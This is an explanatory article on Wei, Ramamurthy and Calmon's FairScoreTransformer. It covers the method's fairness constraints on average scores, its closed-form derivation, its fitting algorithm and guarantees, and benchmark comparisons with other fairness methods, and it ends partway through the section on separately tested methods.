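# Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification (Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon, AISTATS 2020)

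## Scores, group fairness and the problem the paper addresses

*Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification* (2020) is a paper on algorithmic fairness by Dennis Wei and Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy of IBM Research and Flavio Calmon of Harvard University. It introduced FairScoreTransformer (FST), a method that changes a classifier's predicted probabilities as little as possible while bringing their averages close together across groups such as men and women. Fair classification studies how a classifier's outputs or errors differ between groups defined by a protected attribute, such as race or gender. Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon focused more on the probabilities themselves than much of the earlier work, which dealt with yes-or-no decisions.

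The work exists in three versions. The 2020 paper, from the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics (AISTATS), states the problem, gives a formula for the best transformation and compares FST with ten other methods. A longer preprint from December 2019, Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019), *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*, adds a consistency theorem, which shows that the parameters FST fits become as good as the best possible ones as the training sample grows. It also has a paragraph on the method's limitations. The 78-page journal version, Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2021), *Optimized Score Transformation for Consistent Fair Classification*, adds guarantees for finite samples. All three versions use the same fairness criteria.

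### Scores and thresholds

A score is a classifier's predicted probability that a case belongs to the positive class. In lending, the positive class might be the applicants who repay on time, and a score of 0.7 then means a 70% chance of repayment given the applicant's credit history. Write X for the features of a case, Y for its outcome (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and A for the protected attribute. The original score is

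r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x),

the true probability of a positive outcome given the features x. Nobody knows this number outside the population limit, the idealized case in which the true probability distributions are known. In practice a trained classifier, for instance a logistic regression, supplies an estimate of it. FST turns the original score into a transformed score, r'(x).

To decide on loans, a lender usually approves everyone whose score is above a threshold. The best threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Let c be the relative cost of a false positive (a loan to someone who defaults) and 1 − c the relative cost of a false negative (a refusal to someone who would have repaid). Approving an applicant with score r costs c(1 − r) on average and refusing costs (1 − c)r, so approval costs less exactly when r is greater than c. If a default costs three times as much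 as a lost customer, c is 0.75 and the lender refuses an applicant with a score of 0.7. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5 and the lender approves the same applicant.

In the journal version, Wei and colleagues argue for making the scores fair, and not just the decisions, because the score is often what the modeler delivers. A hospital may want a patient's risk of stroke as a number. A hiring manager may weigh a predicted probability of success in the job against interviewers' reports, and no algorithm controls that weighing. Fair scores do not ensure that the manager decides fairly, so Wei and colleagues suggest using them alongside other measures.

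### Three places to intervene

Fairness methods fall into three kinds, depending on what they change. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some records more weight. In-processing changes the training procedure, typically by adding a fairness constraint. Post-processing changes the outputs of a trained classifier. FST is most naturally a post-processing method, but a data owner can also use its transformed scores to reweight training data before someone else trains a model on that data.

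Wei and colleagues give three reasons for working outside the training procedure:

- It may be impossible or undesirable to change the existing classifier, as when a bank has bought its scoring model from a vendor.
- The user may want a free choice of classifier, whether for its accuracy or for some other property such as interpretability.
- A team may want to keep its standard training algorithm, without the extra complexity of accounting for fairness.

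Post-processing suits all three situations. Pre-processing works with any classifier and keeps training standard, but it doesn't help when the model can't be retrained. Some in-processing methods also work with almost any classifier, but they make training more complicated.

### Parity of decisions

Write Ŷ for the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for a positive one. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, means equal rates of positive decisions across groups:

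Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1) for every group a.

Statistical parity does not depend on the actual outcome Y, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to it. A lender could satisfy it by approving creditworthy applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the approval rates were equal. It can also rule out perfect prediction. If 60% of one group and 40% of another would repay, a lender that approved exactly those people would violate statistical parity.

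Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead, which compares only people with the same actual outcome:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y) for every group a and for y = 0 and y = 1.

For y = 1, the condition equalizes true positive rates, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group. For y = 0, it equalizes false positive rates. If the positive class is people who reoffend, this means that defendants who will not reoffend are equally likely to be labeled "high risk" in each group. The lender with perfect foresight satisfies the condition because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups.

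### Parity of average scores

FST works with versions of these two criteria in which average scores take the place of rates of decisions. Mean score parity, the counterpart of statistical parity, is the condition

−ε ≤ E[r'(X) | A = a] − E[r'(X)] ≤ ε for every group a,

where E stands for the average over the population. The tolerance ε is the largest deviation from parity that the constraint allows. Generalized equalized odds adds the actual outcome:

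−ε ≤ E[r'(X) | A = a, Y = y] − E[r'(X) | Y = y] ≤ ε for every group a and for y = 0 and y = 1.

In other words, average scores are nearly equal across groups among people with the same actual outcome. The word "generalized" comes from *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan, Wu and colleagues, 2017), which defined a generalized false positive rate as the average score among people whose outcome was negative. If every score were 0 or 1, this would be the ordinary false positive rate.

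Both constraints compare each group with the overall mean rather than with the other groups, so two groups may differ by up to 2ε. For example, if two groups of equal size have an overall mean of 0.40 and the tolerance ε is 0.05, group means of 0.35 and 0.45 satisfy mean score parity, although they are 0.10 apart. When two groups differ in size, the largest permitted gap is smaller because the overall mean is closer to the larger group's mean. If one of the two groups makes up 90% of the population, the gap can be at most about 1.1ε.

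The same framework covers any criterion that can be written as linear inequalities in conditional average scores. For example, a criterion might require the ratio of a group's mean score to the overall mean to lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which becomes linear after multiplying through by the overall mean. Wei and colleagues accepted the restriction to this family because it allows a closed-form solution.

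### Equal means and unequal decisions

Under this restriction, scores can satisfy mean score parity while the decisions based on them still differ between groups. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Both groups have a mean of 0.5, so mean score parity holds exactly, with ε = 0. A threshold of 0.6 selects nobody from group A and half of group B. A threshold of 0.4 selects everyone in group A and still half of group B, so even the direction of the disparity depends on the threshold.

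Mean score parity would amount to statistical parity if lenders approved applicants at random with probability equal to their scores, so that an applicant with a score of 0.7 had a 70% chance of a loan. Each group's approval rate would then be its average score. But lenders usually apply a threshold, and statistical parity at every threshold requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in each group. Similarly, Hardt and colleagues point out that if the score is independent of the protected attribute given the outcome, decisions made at any threshold satisfy equalized odds. FST constrains only the means, and in the preprint Wei and colleagues caution that thresholding the transformed scores may harm the fairness guarantees.

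### When the protected attribute is missing

Many post-processing methods require each person's group at prediction time. The method of Hardt and colleagues, for example, applies different thresholds, some of them randomized, to different groups. But *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains* (Schumann, Beutel and Qian, 2019) notes that demographic attributes are often hard to observe, which leads practitioners to evaluate fairness with proxies.

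In other cases the obstacle is legal, because disparate-treatment rules forbid treating people differently on the basis of a protected attribute. The U.S. Code, in *The Public Health and Welfare* (2011), makes it unlawful to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or to use different cutoffs for them, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring model's score counts as such a test, a post-processing step that adjusts the score according to an applicant's race appears to violate this provision.

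Deleting the protected attribute A from the data does not by itself produce fair scores, because other features often predict it. Hardt and colleagues call these features redundant encodings. In FST, the features X can include or exclude A, though including it can give a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness. When X excludes A, a second classifier uses the remaining features to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group, and the transformation relies on that estimate. Training still requires data that record A. Using an inferred attribute also may not satisfy a law against adjusting scores by race, because the score then depends on a guess about the person's race.

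### The quality of a score

This literature repeatedly uses three measures of how good a score is. A score is calibrated if a fraction s of the cases given score s have a positive outcome. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, so lower is better. The AUC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half.

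Suppose the scores in the two-group example are calibrated, so half of each group has a positive outcome. Group A's uniform score of 0.5 then gives a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Group B's scores give a Brier score of 0.09 and an AUC of 0.9. The scores satisfy mean score parity but violate generalized equalized odds, because people with a positive outcome have an average score of 0.5 in group A and 0.82 in group B.

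Calibration can also conflict with the fairness constraints. Within a group, a calibrated score averages out to the group's base rate, its share of positive outcomes. If two groups of equal size have base rates of 60% and 40%, their calibrated means lie 0.1 above and below the overall mean, and any tolerance smaller than 0.1 forces the scores of at least one group out of calibration. Generalized equalized odds runs into a similar difficulty. Pleiss and colleagues show that a calibrated score in a group with base rate μ satisfies

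μ × (generalized false negative rate) = (1 − μ) × (generalized false positive rate),

where the generalized false negative rate is one minus the average score among people with a positive outcome. At a base rate of 60% the false positive rate must be one and a half times the false negative rate, and at 40% it must be two thirds of it. Two such groups can share both rates only if both rates are zero, which takes a perfect predictor. FST does not require its transformed scores to be calibrated.

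What it does require is that they stay close to the original ones, and the measure of closeness is cross-entropy, or log loss: the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A score of 0.7 incurs a loss of about 0.36 if the applicant repays and 1.20 if the applicant defaults. Averaged over the true probabilities, the loss of a transformed score is

E[−r(X) log r'(X) − (1 − r(X)) log(1 − r'(X))].

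Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon seek the r' that minimizes this quantity while satisfying mean score parity or generalized equalized odds. Without a constraint, the solution is r' = r, so any increase in the loss above its value at r is due to the fairness condition.

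## The optimal transformation: derivation, algorithm and guarantees

For mean score parity, the problem is to find the transformed score r' with the lowest expected cross-entropy among those that keep each group's average score within ε of the overall average. Each combination of features x has its own r'(x), so there may be millions of unknowns. Wei and colleagues reduce them to one number per group, or two per group for generalized equalized odds. Given those numbers, a formula turns any original score into its transformed score.

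### Deriving the formula

The derivation uses Lagrange multipliers, which replace each constraint with a price for pushing against it. The first step is to rewrite a group's average score as a weighted average over the whole population:

E[r'(X) | A = a] = E[r'(X) × Pr(A = a | X) / Pr(A = a)].

Each group then gets a multiplier λₐ. It is positive if the group's average would otherwise be too high, negative if it would be too low, and zero if the constraint makes no difference. Combining the priced constraints with the negative of the cross-entropy gives the Lagrangian,

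E[r log r' + (1 − r) log(1 − r') − μr'] + ε Σₐ |λₐ|,

where r, r' and μ all depend on X, and

μ(x) = Σₐ λₐ × (Pr(A = a | X = x) / Pr(A = a) − 1).

For given multipliers, the best r' is the one that maximizes the Lagrangian. The choice of r' at one x has no effect on the terms for any other x, so each can be maximized separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r/r' − (1 − r)/(1 − r') = μ.

Multiplying through by r'(1 − r') turns this into r − r' = μr'(1 − r'), which is a quadratic equation in r'. Only one of its roots lies between 0 and 1:

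r' = [1 + μ − √((1 + μ)² − 4rμ)] / (2μ), or r' = r if μ = 0.

A positive μ lowers the score and a negative μ raises it. The score changes by |μ|r'(1 − r'), which for a given μ is largest when the transformed score r' is near 0.5.

If the features include the protected attribute, everyone in a group has the same μ. If they don't, μ(x) is an average of the groups' values, weighted by the person's estimated probability of belonging to each group. With two groups of equal size, someone equally likely to belong to either has μ = 0 and keeps the original score.

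Substituting the formula for r' into the Lagrangian leaves a function of the multipliers alone. The dual problem is to minimize this function, which gives the multipliers. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also global. With two groups, it has two unknowns under mean score parity and four under generalized equalized odds. When ε is positive, a group with a nonzero multiplier ends up with an average exactly ε above or below the overall average.

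### When the order of scores survives

For a fixed μ, a higher original score always gives a higher transformed score, because the slope

dr'/dr = 1/√((1 + μ)² − 4rμ)

is positive. Under mean score parity with the attribute among the features, FST therefore never changes the ranking within a group, and each group's own AUC stays the same. The ranking between members of different groups can change.

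Under generalized equalized odds, the constraints depend on the outcome, so μ depends on each outcome's probability, and hence on r. If the features include A, then μ = α + βr within each group, for constants α and β. The slope becomes (1 − βr'(1 − r'))/√((1 + μ)² − 4rμ). Since r'(1 − r') is at most 1/4, the transformation preserves the ranking within the group if β is at most 4. A larger β can reverse the order of some people's scores.

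### An example with two groups

Suppose two groups of equal size apply for loans, the lender knows each applicant's group, and the tolerance ε is 0. The original scores are the true repayment rates. Each group has two scores, and half of its applicants have each one.

| Group | Original score | μ | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −10/21 | 0.3 |
| A | 0.6 | −10/21 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.4 | +10/21 | 0.3 |
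| B | 0.8 | +10/21 | 0.7 |

For the first row, the square root in the formula is 17/21, so r' = (11/21 − 17/21)/(−20/21) = 0.3. The group averages were 0.4 and 0.6, and both are now 0.5. Mean cross-entropy rises from about 0.587 to 0.611 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), an increase of about 4%. No other scores with equal group averages have a lower cross-entropy.

The transformed score is no longer calibrated within groups. Among applicants with a transformed score of 0.7, 60% of group A and 80% of group B repay. A lender who reads 0.7 as a 70% chance of repayment therefore overestimates repayment in group A and underestimates it in group B. The repayment rate for the two groups combined is still 70%, but only because equal numbers from each group receive this score.

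This is a serious objection if the score is the final product, as with a patient's risk of stroke. But no other method could have avoided the problem here. Calibrated scores can't have equal averages when the base rates are 40% in group A and 60% in group B. By the identity of Pleiss and colleagues, they can't satisfy exact generalized equalized odds either, unless prediction is perfect. Some loss of calibration therefore comes from the constraint rather than from FST, though this doesn't show that the constraint is worth the loss. The original scores would already pass with a tolerance of 0.1, so how much calibration is lost depends on the choice of ε.

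Equalizing the groups' average scores also doesn't equalize the average scores of people with the same outcome. Before the transformation, applicants who would repay had an average score of 0.50 in group A and 0.67 in group B. Afterwards, the averages are 0.60 and 0.57, so the gap is smaller but now favors group A.

### Fitting the transformation to data

FST first estimates the probabilities it needs. If no existing classifier supplies the scores, the user can train any classifier that outputs probabilities. Wei and colleagues recommend choosing one whose probabilities are accurate and calibrated, for instance by cross-validating its Brier score. If the features include A, the only other estimates are proportions, such as each group's share of the training data. If they exclude A, a second classifier infers the group from X under mean score parity, and from X and Y under generalized equalized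 odds.

The next step is to solve the dual problem on n training cases. Write r̂ᵢ for the estimated score of case i and μᵢ for its value of μ. For mean score parity, the problem is to

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ g(μᵢ; r̂ᵢ) + ε Σₐ |λₐ|

subject to μᵢ = Σₐ λₐ fₐ(xᵢ) for every case i.

Here g is the expression inside the Lagrangian's expectation, evaluated at the best r', and fₐ(x) is the estimated version of the bracket that multiplies λₐ in the definition of μ. Wei and colleagues solve this with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard algorithm for problems whose objective splits into two parts joined by a linear equation. It lets the μᵢ and the multipliers disagree for a while and penalizes the disagreement. Each round has three updates:

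1. Holding the multipliers fixed, choose each μᵢ to make g small while staying close to the value that the multipliers imply. This is a separate one-variable problem for each case. It reduces to a cubic equation with a closed-form solution, and a computer can solve all n of them in parallel.
2. Holding the μᵢ fixed, choose the multipliers that best reproduce them by least squares, with the added penalty ε Σₐ |λₐ|. This problem has at most two unknowns per group.
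3. For each case, add the remaining gap between μᵢ and the value implied by the multipliers to a running correction. The next round uses these corrections to push the two sides together.

The computation per round grows linearly with n. Wei and colleagues set the weight of the penalty on disagreement to 1 without tuning it, and they leave the speed of convergence to future work.

After finding the multipliers, FST computes μ(x) for each new case and applies the formula. If the user needs yes-or-no decisions, a last step picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the training set, with no fairness constraint.

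### Reweighting the training data

In the pre-processing variant, each case xᵢ appears twice in a new training set, once with a positive label and weight r'(xᵢ) and once with a negative label and weight 1 − r'(xᵢ). For example, a loan applicant with a transformed score of 0.7 appears as repaid with weight 0.7 and as defaulted with weight 0.3. The modeler then trains an ordinary classifier on the weighted data. Changing the features as well would not improve the objective or help meet the constraints, because both depend only on the scores.

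The data owner does not control the modeler's classifier, so Wei and colleagues assume that it approximates r' or a thresholded version of it. A competent modeler who tries to predict the new labels will roughly satisfy this assumption, since r' is the best possible prediction of them. The assumption fails if the modeler is incompetent or is trying to discriminate. Even with a competent modeler, errors in the original classifier carry over into the weights, and the modeler's classifier adds its own errors.

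### Guarantees with estimated probabilities

The formula is exactly optimal only if the probabilities are the true ones. The consistency theorem in the December 2019 preprint concerns the multipliers. Let J(λ) be the dual objective under the true probabilities, λ* its minimizer, and λ̂ the multipliers that FST fits to n cases. The theorem states that J(λ̂) converges to J(λ*) as n grows, under these assumptions:

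- The protected attribute is available at prediction time.
- The tolerance ε is greater than zero.
- The distribution of the estimated scores converges to that of the true scores.
- Every group's share of the population, and its estimate, stays above some positive minimum, and the estimates converge. For generalized equalized odds this applies to every combination of group and outcome.

The assumption about the scores is too weak as written. In the two-group example with a small positive tolerance, suppose an estimator swapped the scores of groups A and B. The overall distribution of scores would be exactly right, but the fitted multipliers would raise the scores of the wrong group. The journal version rules this out by requiring convergence within each group. In that version's acknowledgments, Wei and colleagues thank a reviewer whose attention to the proofs led them to correct flaws.

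A positive ε keeps the multipliers bounded. Giving everyone the same score satisfies either fairness criterion perfectly and need not raise cross-entropy by more than log 2, so the optimal fair score never raises it by more than that. Σₐ |λₐ| is therefore at most (log 2)/ε. The worked example sets ε = 0, where this bound doesn't apply, so the theorems don't cover it.

The journal version also bounds the error for finite samples. Suppose that m cases serve to estimate the probabilities and a separate n cases serve to fit the multipliers. Let pₐ be group a's share of the population, η a lower bound on every group's share, L the number of multipliers and K = 1/η − 1. Under mean score parity, with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂ and a large enough m, each group's average exceeds the tolerance by at most

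√(2 log(2L/δ₁)) / (√(m pₐ) − √(2 log(2L/δ₁))) + K × [(4K log 2/ε) × √(2 log(2L)/n) + √(2 log(2L/δ₂)/n) + 2/√n].

The excess shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the sample sizes, and it grows when the tolerance is stricter or the smallest group is smaller. The bound is very loose, though. For two groups of equal size, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the permitted excess is greater than 1 when m and n are both 10,000, which guarantees nothing for scores between 0 and 1. At a million cases each it is about 0.10, or twice the tolerance, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 100 million. The result is useful because it proves convergence and shows what slows it down, but it can't certify a transformation fitted to a dataset of ordinary size.

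This bound contains no term for the accuracy of the estimated scores. If the group is known, mean score parity depends only on the transformed scores and the group shares, so FST can equalize average scores across groups even when the classifier is bad. Generalized equalized odds also involves the outcome, and its bound has an extra term for the average error of the estimated scores. If the group has to be inferred, errors in that estimate matter under both criteria.

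A similar bound covers the gap between J(λ̂) and J(λ*). Wei and colleagues also prove that the cross-entropy of the transformed scores converges to the best achievable value, but give no rate. This proof requires the estimated scores to converge to the true ones for each person, not just in distribution. It also relies on a technical condition on the curvature of the dual objective. They consider the condition reasonable but find it hard to say which score distributions satisfy it, and they suggest that a better proof might not need it.

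### Optimal scores and optimal decisions

FST is optimal only for its particular objective and constraints. Under squared error, for example, the optimal transformation would shift every score in a group by the same amount, except for scores that hit 0 or 1. A lender who cares about the cost of wrong decisions has yet another objective.

*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) derives the best decisions for such a lender. These decisions minimize the cost of errors minus λ times a measure of fairness, which is higher when decisions reveal less about the protected attribute. The optimal rule compares the true probability r(x) with a threshold that can vary from person to person. For statistical parity with a known attribute, the threshold is c − λ/2 in one group and c + λ/2 in the other, where c is the threshold without a fairness requirement. If the attribute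 is unknown, the threshold depends on the probability that the person belongs to each group. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) derives a similar rule for two classes, with no shift in the threshold when the unconstrained rule is already fair.

Thresholding FST's scores also amounts to using group-specific thresholds. Wei and colleagues show that r' is above c exactly when

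r > c + c(1 − c)μ.

In the two-group example with c = 0.5, this gives thresholds of about 0.38 for group A and 0.62 for group B. When the groups are equal in size, the two thresholds are equally far from c, as in Menon and Williamson's rule. When the sizes differ, FST moves the smaller group's threshold further.

But the two methods set the size of the shift differently. FST derives it from average scores. If the averages already match, as in the earlier example of one group with uniform scores and one with split scores, FST sets μ = 0 and leaves any disparity in decisions unchanged. Optimizing the decisions directly is better for someone who needs parity of decisions at a known threshold. FST makes more sense when the threshold is unknown or the score itself is the product.

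Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) also characterized optimal fair decisions for known probabilities. According to Wei and colleagues, neither that paper nor Menon and Williamson's gave an algorithm for computing the multipliers or thresholds. Menon and Williamson did propose a practical procedure, which trains separate probability estimators for the outcome and the protected attribute and combines them. Their problem takes λ as an input, whereas FST takes a tolerance and computes the multipliers that meet it.

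Wei and colleagues identify the method of Celis and colleagues (2019) as the closest to theirs. It also solves a fairness-constrained problem through its dual, but it minimizes the rate of wrong decisions, which is linear in the classifier's output. Several outputs can therefore tie for the maximum of the Lagrangian, and some of them may violate the constraints. Cross-entropy is strictly curved, so FST has a single maximizer and can read the solution off the formula. The method of Celis and colleagues handles a wider class of fairness measures, including ratios with the classifier's output in both the numerator and the denominator. But it works during training and solves a series of subproblems, whereas FST solves only one. *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing* (2024) later showed optimal fair decisions as resulting from a "fairness cost" added to the loss, and the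 term μr' plays the same role in FST's Lagrangian.

FST minimizes cross-entropy, which is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) from the original distribution to the transformed one. Jiang and Nachum's formulation, first posted in 2019, starts from a different premise and minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction. Wei and colleagues defend their direction by its link to log loss, the usual way to judge predicted probabilities against outcomes. With the direction reversed, the solution multiplies each person's odds, r/(1 − r), by e^(−μ). In the two-group example, this would give both groups scores of about 0.29 and 0.71 instead of 0.30 and 0.70.

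## The benchmark against ten other fairness methods

The finite-sample bounds are too loose to predict how FST performs on a dataset of ordinary size, so the evidence for its performance there comes from experiments. Wei and colleagues compared FST with ten existing methods: three that post-process, three that pre-process and four that intervene during training.

### The rival post-processing methods

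The method of Hardt and colleagues starts from a classifier's yes-or-no decisions and changes some of them at random. With two groups, it has four parameters. Each group has one probability of approval for people the classifier approved and another for people it refused. The error rates and expected loss are linear in these probabilities, so a linear program can find the values that minimize expected loss while giving both groups the same true and false positive rates.

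Suppose half of each group would repay and both kinds of error count equally. The classifier has a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, but a true positive rate of 80% in group A and only 60% in group B. Randomly changing decisions can't raise group B's true positive rate without also raising its false positive rate. The linear program therefore leaves group B's decisions unchanged and makes group A's worse. It approves 73% of the group A applicants whom the classifier approved and 7% of those it refused, which lowers group A's true positive rate to 60% and keeps its false positive rate at 20%.

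Kamiran, Karim and Zhang's reject option method (2012) changes decisions only for people whose scores fall within a band around the threshold. In that band, everyone in the disadvantaged group gets the positive decision and everyone in the advantaged group gets the negative one. With a threshold of 0.5 and a band from 0.4 to 0.6, a lender would approve a disadvantaged applicant who scores 0.42 and refuse an advantaged one who scores 0.58. The original method addressed only statistical parity. Wei and colleagues used a version from the open-source toolkit AI Fairness 360 that can also be used for equalized odds.

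Wasserstein post-processing changes the scores themselves. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) sought scores independent of the protected attribute. They measured the remaining dependence with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average amount by which scores must move to turn one distribution into another. Their fast algorithm sorts each group's scores into quantile bins and maps each bin to the matching bin of a common distribution, which is a kind of average of the group distributions. An applicant at the 80th percentile of her group gets roughly the score at the 80th percentile of the common distribution. Approval rates are then nearly equal across groups at every threshold, which mean score parity alone does not ensure.

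### The other seven methods

Massaging and reweighing come from Kamiran and Calders (2012). Massaging relabels training records near the decision boundary, changing some negatives in the disadvantaged group to positives and the same number of positives in the advantaged group to negatives. Reweighing keeps the labels but weights the records so that group and outcome are independent in the weighted data. Optimized pre-processing, by Calmon and colleagues (2017), randomly changes features and labels, with probabilities that limit discrimination while keeping the data close to the original. Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon all worked on both this method and FST.

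The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues (2018) trains an ordinary classifier repeatedly, changing how heavily it penalizes errors on individual cases to reduce violations of the fairness constraint. It returns several classifiers with a probability for each. Zafar and colleagues published two methods in 2017. Their "fairness constraints" method limits the covariance between the protected attribute and a person's distance from the decision boundary. Their "disparate mistreatment" method applies a similar limit to misclassified people to equalize error rates. Fair empirical risk minimization, by Donini and colleagues (2018), minimizes training error while keeping the loss on positive cases similar across groups.

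Wei and colleagues summarize what each method can do as follows. "No attribute needed" means the method does not need the protected attribute at prediction time, and "adjustable" means the user can choose how much disparity to allow.

| Method | Stage | Statistical parity | Equalized odds | No attribute needed | Gives scores | Adjustable | Any classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massaging, reweighing | Pre | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
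| Optimized pre-processing | Pre | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardt and colleagues | Post | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reject option | Post | Yes | In the toolkit version | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wasserstein post-processing | Post | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fairness constraints | In | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disparate mistreatment | In | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
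| Fair empirical risk minimization | In | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reductions | In | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FST | Pre, post | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the reductions method matches FST in every column of the table after the stage column. But Wei and colleagues chose the columns. A column for parity at every threshold would favor Wasserstein post-processing over FST, which would fail that criterion. They also rate fair empirical risk minimization generously, since its published version equalizes only true positive rates.

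### Data and design

The journal version gives these figures for the four datasets:

| Dataset | Outcome to predict | Records | Columns after encoding | Protected attribute (majority group's share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 45,222 | 98 | Gender (67.5%), race (86.0%) |
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | 6,167 | 401 | Gender (81.0%), race (65.9%) |
| German credit | Good or bad credit risk | 1,000 | 58 | Age (85.1%) |
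| MEPS | Heavy use of medical care | 15,830 | 138 | Race (64.3%) |

The Adult dataset comes from US census data. The news organization ProPublica assembled the COMPAS data from Florida defendants' records to examine COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. MEPS is the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey. Each protected attribute had two values because many of the other methods can't handle more.

Wei and colleagues randomly split each dataset ten times into 75% training and 25% test data, and used the same splits for every method. They used logistic regression and gradient boosting as the underlying classifiers. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They tuned each classifier once per training set and used the same settings for all methods. In the main experiments, the features included the protected attribute because the three other post-processing methods require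 it.

The benchmark includes three variants of FST. The post-processing variant fits its multipliers on the training data and then transforms the score of each test case. The batch variant fits them on the test cases. This is possible because the fitting doesn't use outcomes, but a user must have all the cases before scoring any of them. The pre-processing variant trains a second classifier on reweighted data.

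For each method, Wei and colleagues plotted predictive performance against the disparity between groups, averaged over the ten splits. They measured performance by Brier score and AUC for scores, and by accuracy for decisions. A method is on the frontier of a plot if no other result has both a smaller disparity and better performance.

### Results for scores

On Brier score, FST's post-processing and batch variants were at least as good as every other method, with a slight exception for gradient boosting on MEPS. Another small exception appears in the journal version, for AUC with gradient boosting on Adult when gender is the protected attribute. FST's main advantage was reaching smaller disparities in average scores than the other methods could, especially under generalized equalized odds.

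These plots include far fewer than ten other methods, however, because the method of Hardt and colleagues and the reject option don't produce scores, and several others handle only statistical parity. For generalized equalized odds, the main score plots compare FST only with reductions. The plots for mean score parity include more methods. In these, Wasserstein post-processing achieved low disparity but sometimes had a worse Brier score or AUC. Reweighing was on the frontier but left a substantial disparity, and other methods often beat massaging on both disparity and predictive performance.

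The test also suits FST because FST minimizes log loss, which favors much the same predictions as the Brier score, under constraints on the same averages that the plots measure. Reductions instead optimizes for correct decisions. Wei and colleagues also computed the Brier score for reductions by scoring each of its classifiers separately and averaging the results. A user could instead average the classifiers' predictions for each person, which never gives a worse Brier score and usually gives a better one, because squared error is convex. The plots may therefore understate how good reductions can be as a source of scores.

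### Results for decisions

The post-processing and batch variants usually came close to the best method's accuracy and sometimes had the highest accuracy themselves. This is a good result for a method that considers decisions only in its last step, but the differences between methods were often small. For example, the plotted accuracies on Adult with gender, logistic regression and statistical parity all lie between roughly 82% and 85%.

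FST's main weakness was that it could not always reduce the disparity in decisions as far as the other methods could, particularly on Adult. This is because FST constrains average scores, which can be equal across groups while approval rates differ. A lender who needs a very small gap in approval rates might not find any FST tolerance that achieves it.

The reject option came close to the best method in many cases, but not on MEPS, on COMPAS with gender, or at small disparities. The method of Hardt and colleagues was less competitive and offers a single result rather than a choice of trade-offs. Fairness constraints, which ran only with logistic regression and statistical parity, barely reduced disparity on COMPAS and MEPS. Wei and colleagues suggest the large number of columns may be the reason.

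Reductions was the strongest competing method as of 2020. It matched FST's range of uses and often produced smaller disparities in decisions. But it called the underlying training algorithm nearly 30 times on average, compared with once for FST's post-processing and batch variants and twice for its pre-processing variant. This difference may not matter with a quick logistic regression, but with a large model it could determine which method to use. Reductions also picks among its classifiers at random, so two identical applicants can get different decisions, which some lenders would find hard to defend.

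### The pre-processing variant

FST's pre-processing variant was less reliable than the other two. With gradient boosting, it had worse Brier scores on Adult and MEPS and worse accuracy on Adult. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the second classifier, which only approximates the transformed scores. With logistic regression, however, the variant was among the best methods for accuracy on COMPAS.

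It failed outright with linear support vector machines, which separate the classes with a boundary rather than estimating probabilities. Wei and colleagues suspect that weights based on probabilities don't suit such a classifier. This weakens the case for publishing reweighted data, since the data owner can't know which classifier others will train on it.

### Without the protected attribute, and with four groups

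Wei and colleagues repeated the experiments with the protected attribute excluded from the features. This removed the other three post-processing methods from the comparison, and FST had to infer each person's group. On Adult with gender, FST's post-processing and batch variants still had the best Brier scores. Reductions reached smaller disparities in decisions and sometimes had slightly better trade-offs for AUC and accuracy. On COMPAS with race, the methods differed less, and FST's pre-processing variant no longer lagged. FST's advantage in Brier score therefore doesn't depend on being given each person's group, at least on Adult.

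The journal version adds a test with four groups on Adult: White men, Black men, White women and Black women. Disparity is the largest gap between any two groups. FST again reduced the gaps in average scores more than the gaps in decisions. The test doesn't compare FST with other methods, so it shows only that FST can run with more than two groups.

In this test the batch variant did better than the post-processing variant under equalized odds, whereas the two had been close with two groups. Equalized odds with four groups involves eight combinations of group and outcome. Some contain few people, so multipliers that fit the training data may fit the test data less well. The batch variant partly avoids this by fitting on the test cases. But that gives it an advantage over the other methods, which were fitted only on the training data, so it is fairer to compare them with the post-processing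 variant.

### Three methods that needed separate tests

Optimized pre-processing did not scale beyond about five features. It was not competitive with FST on a reduced version of Adult, and Wei and colleagues could not get reasonable results from it on the other datasets.

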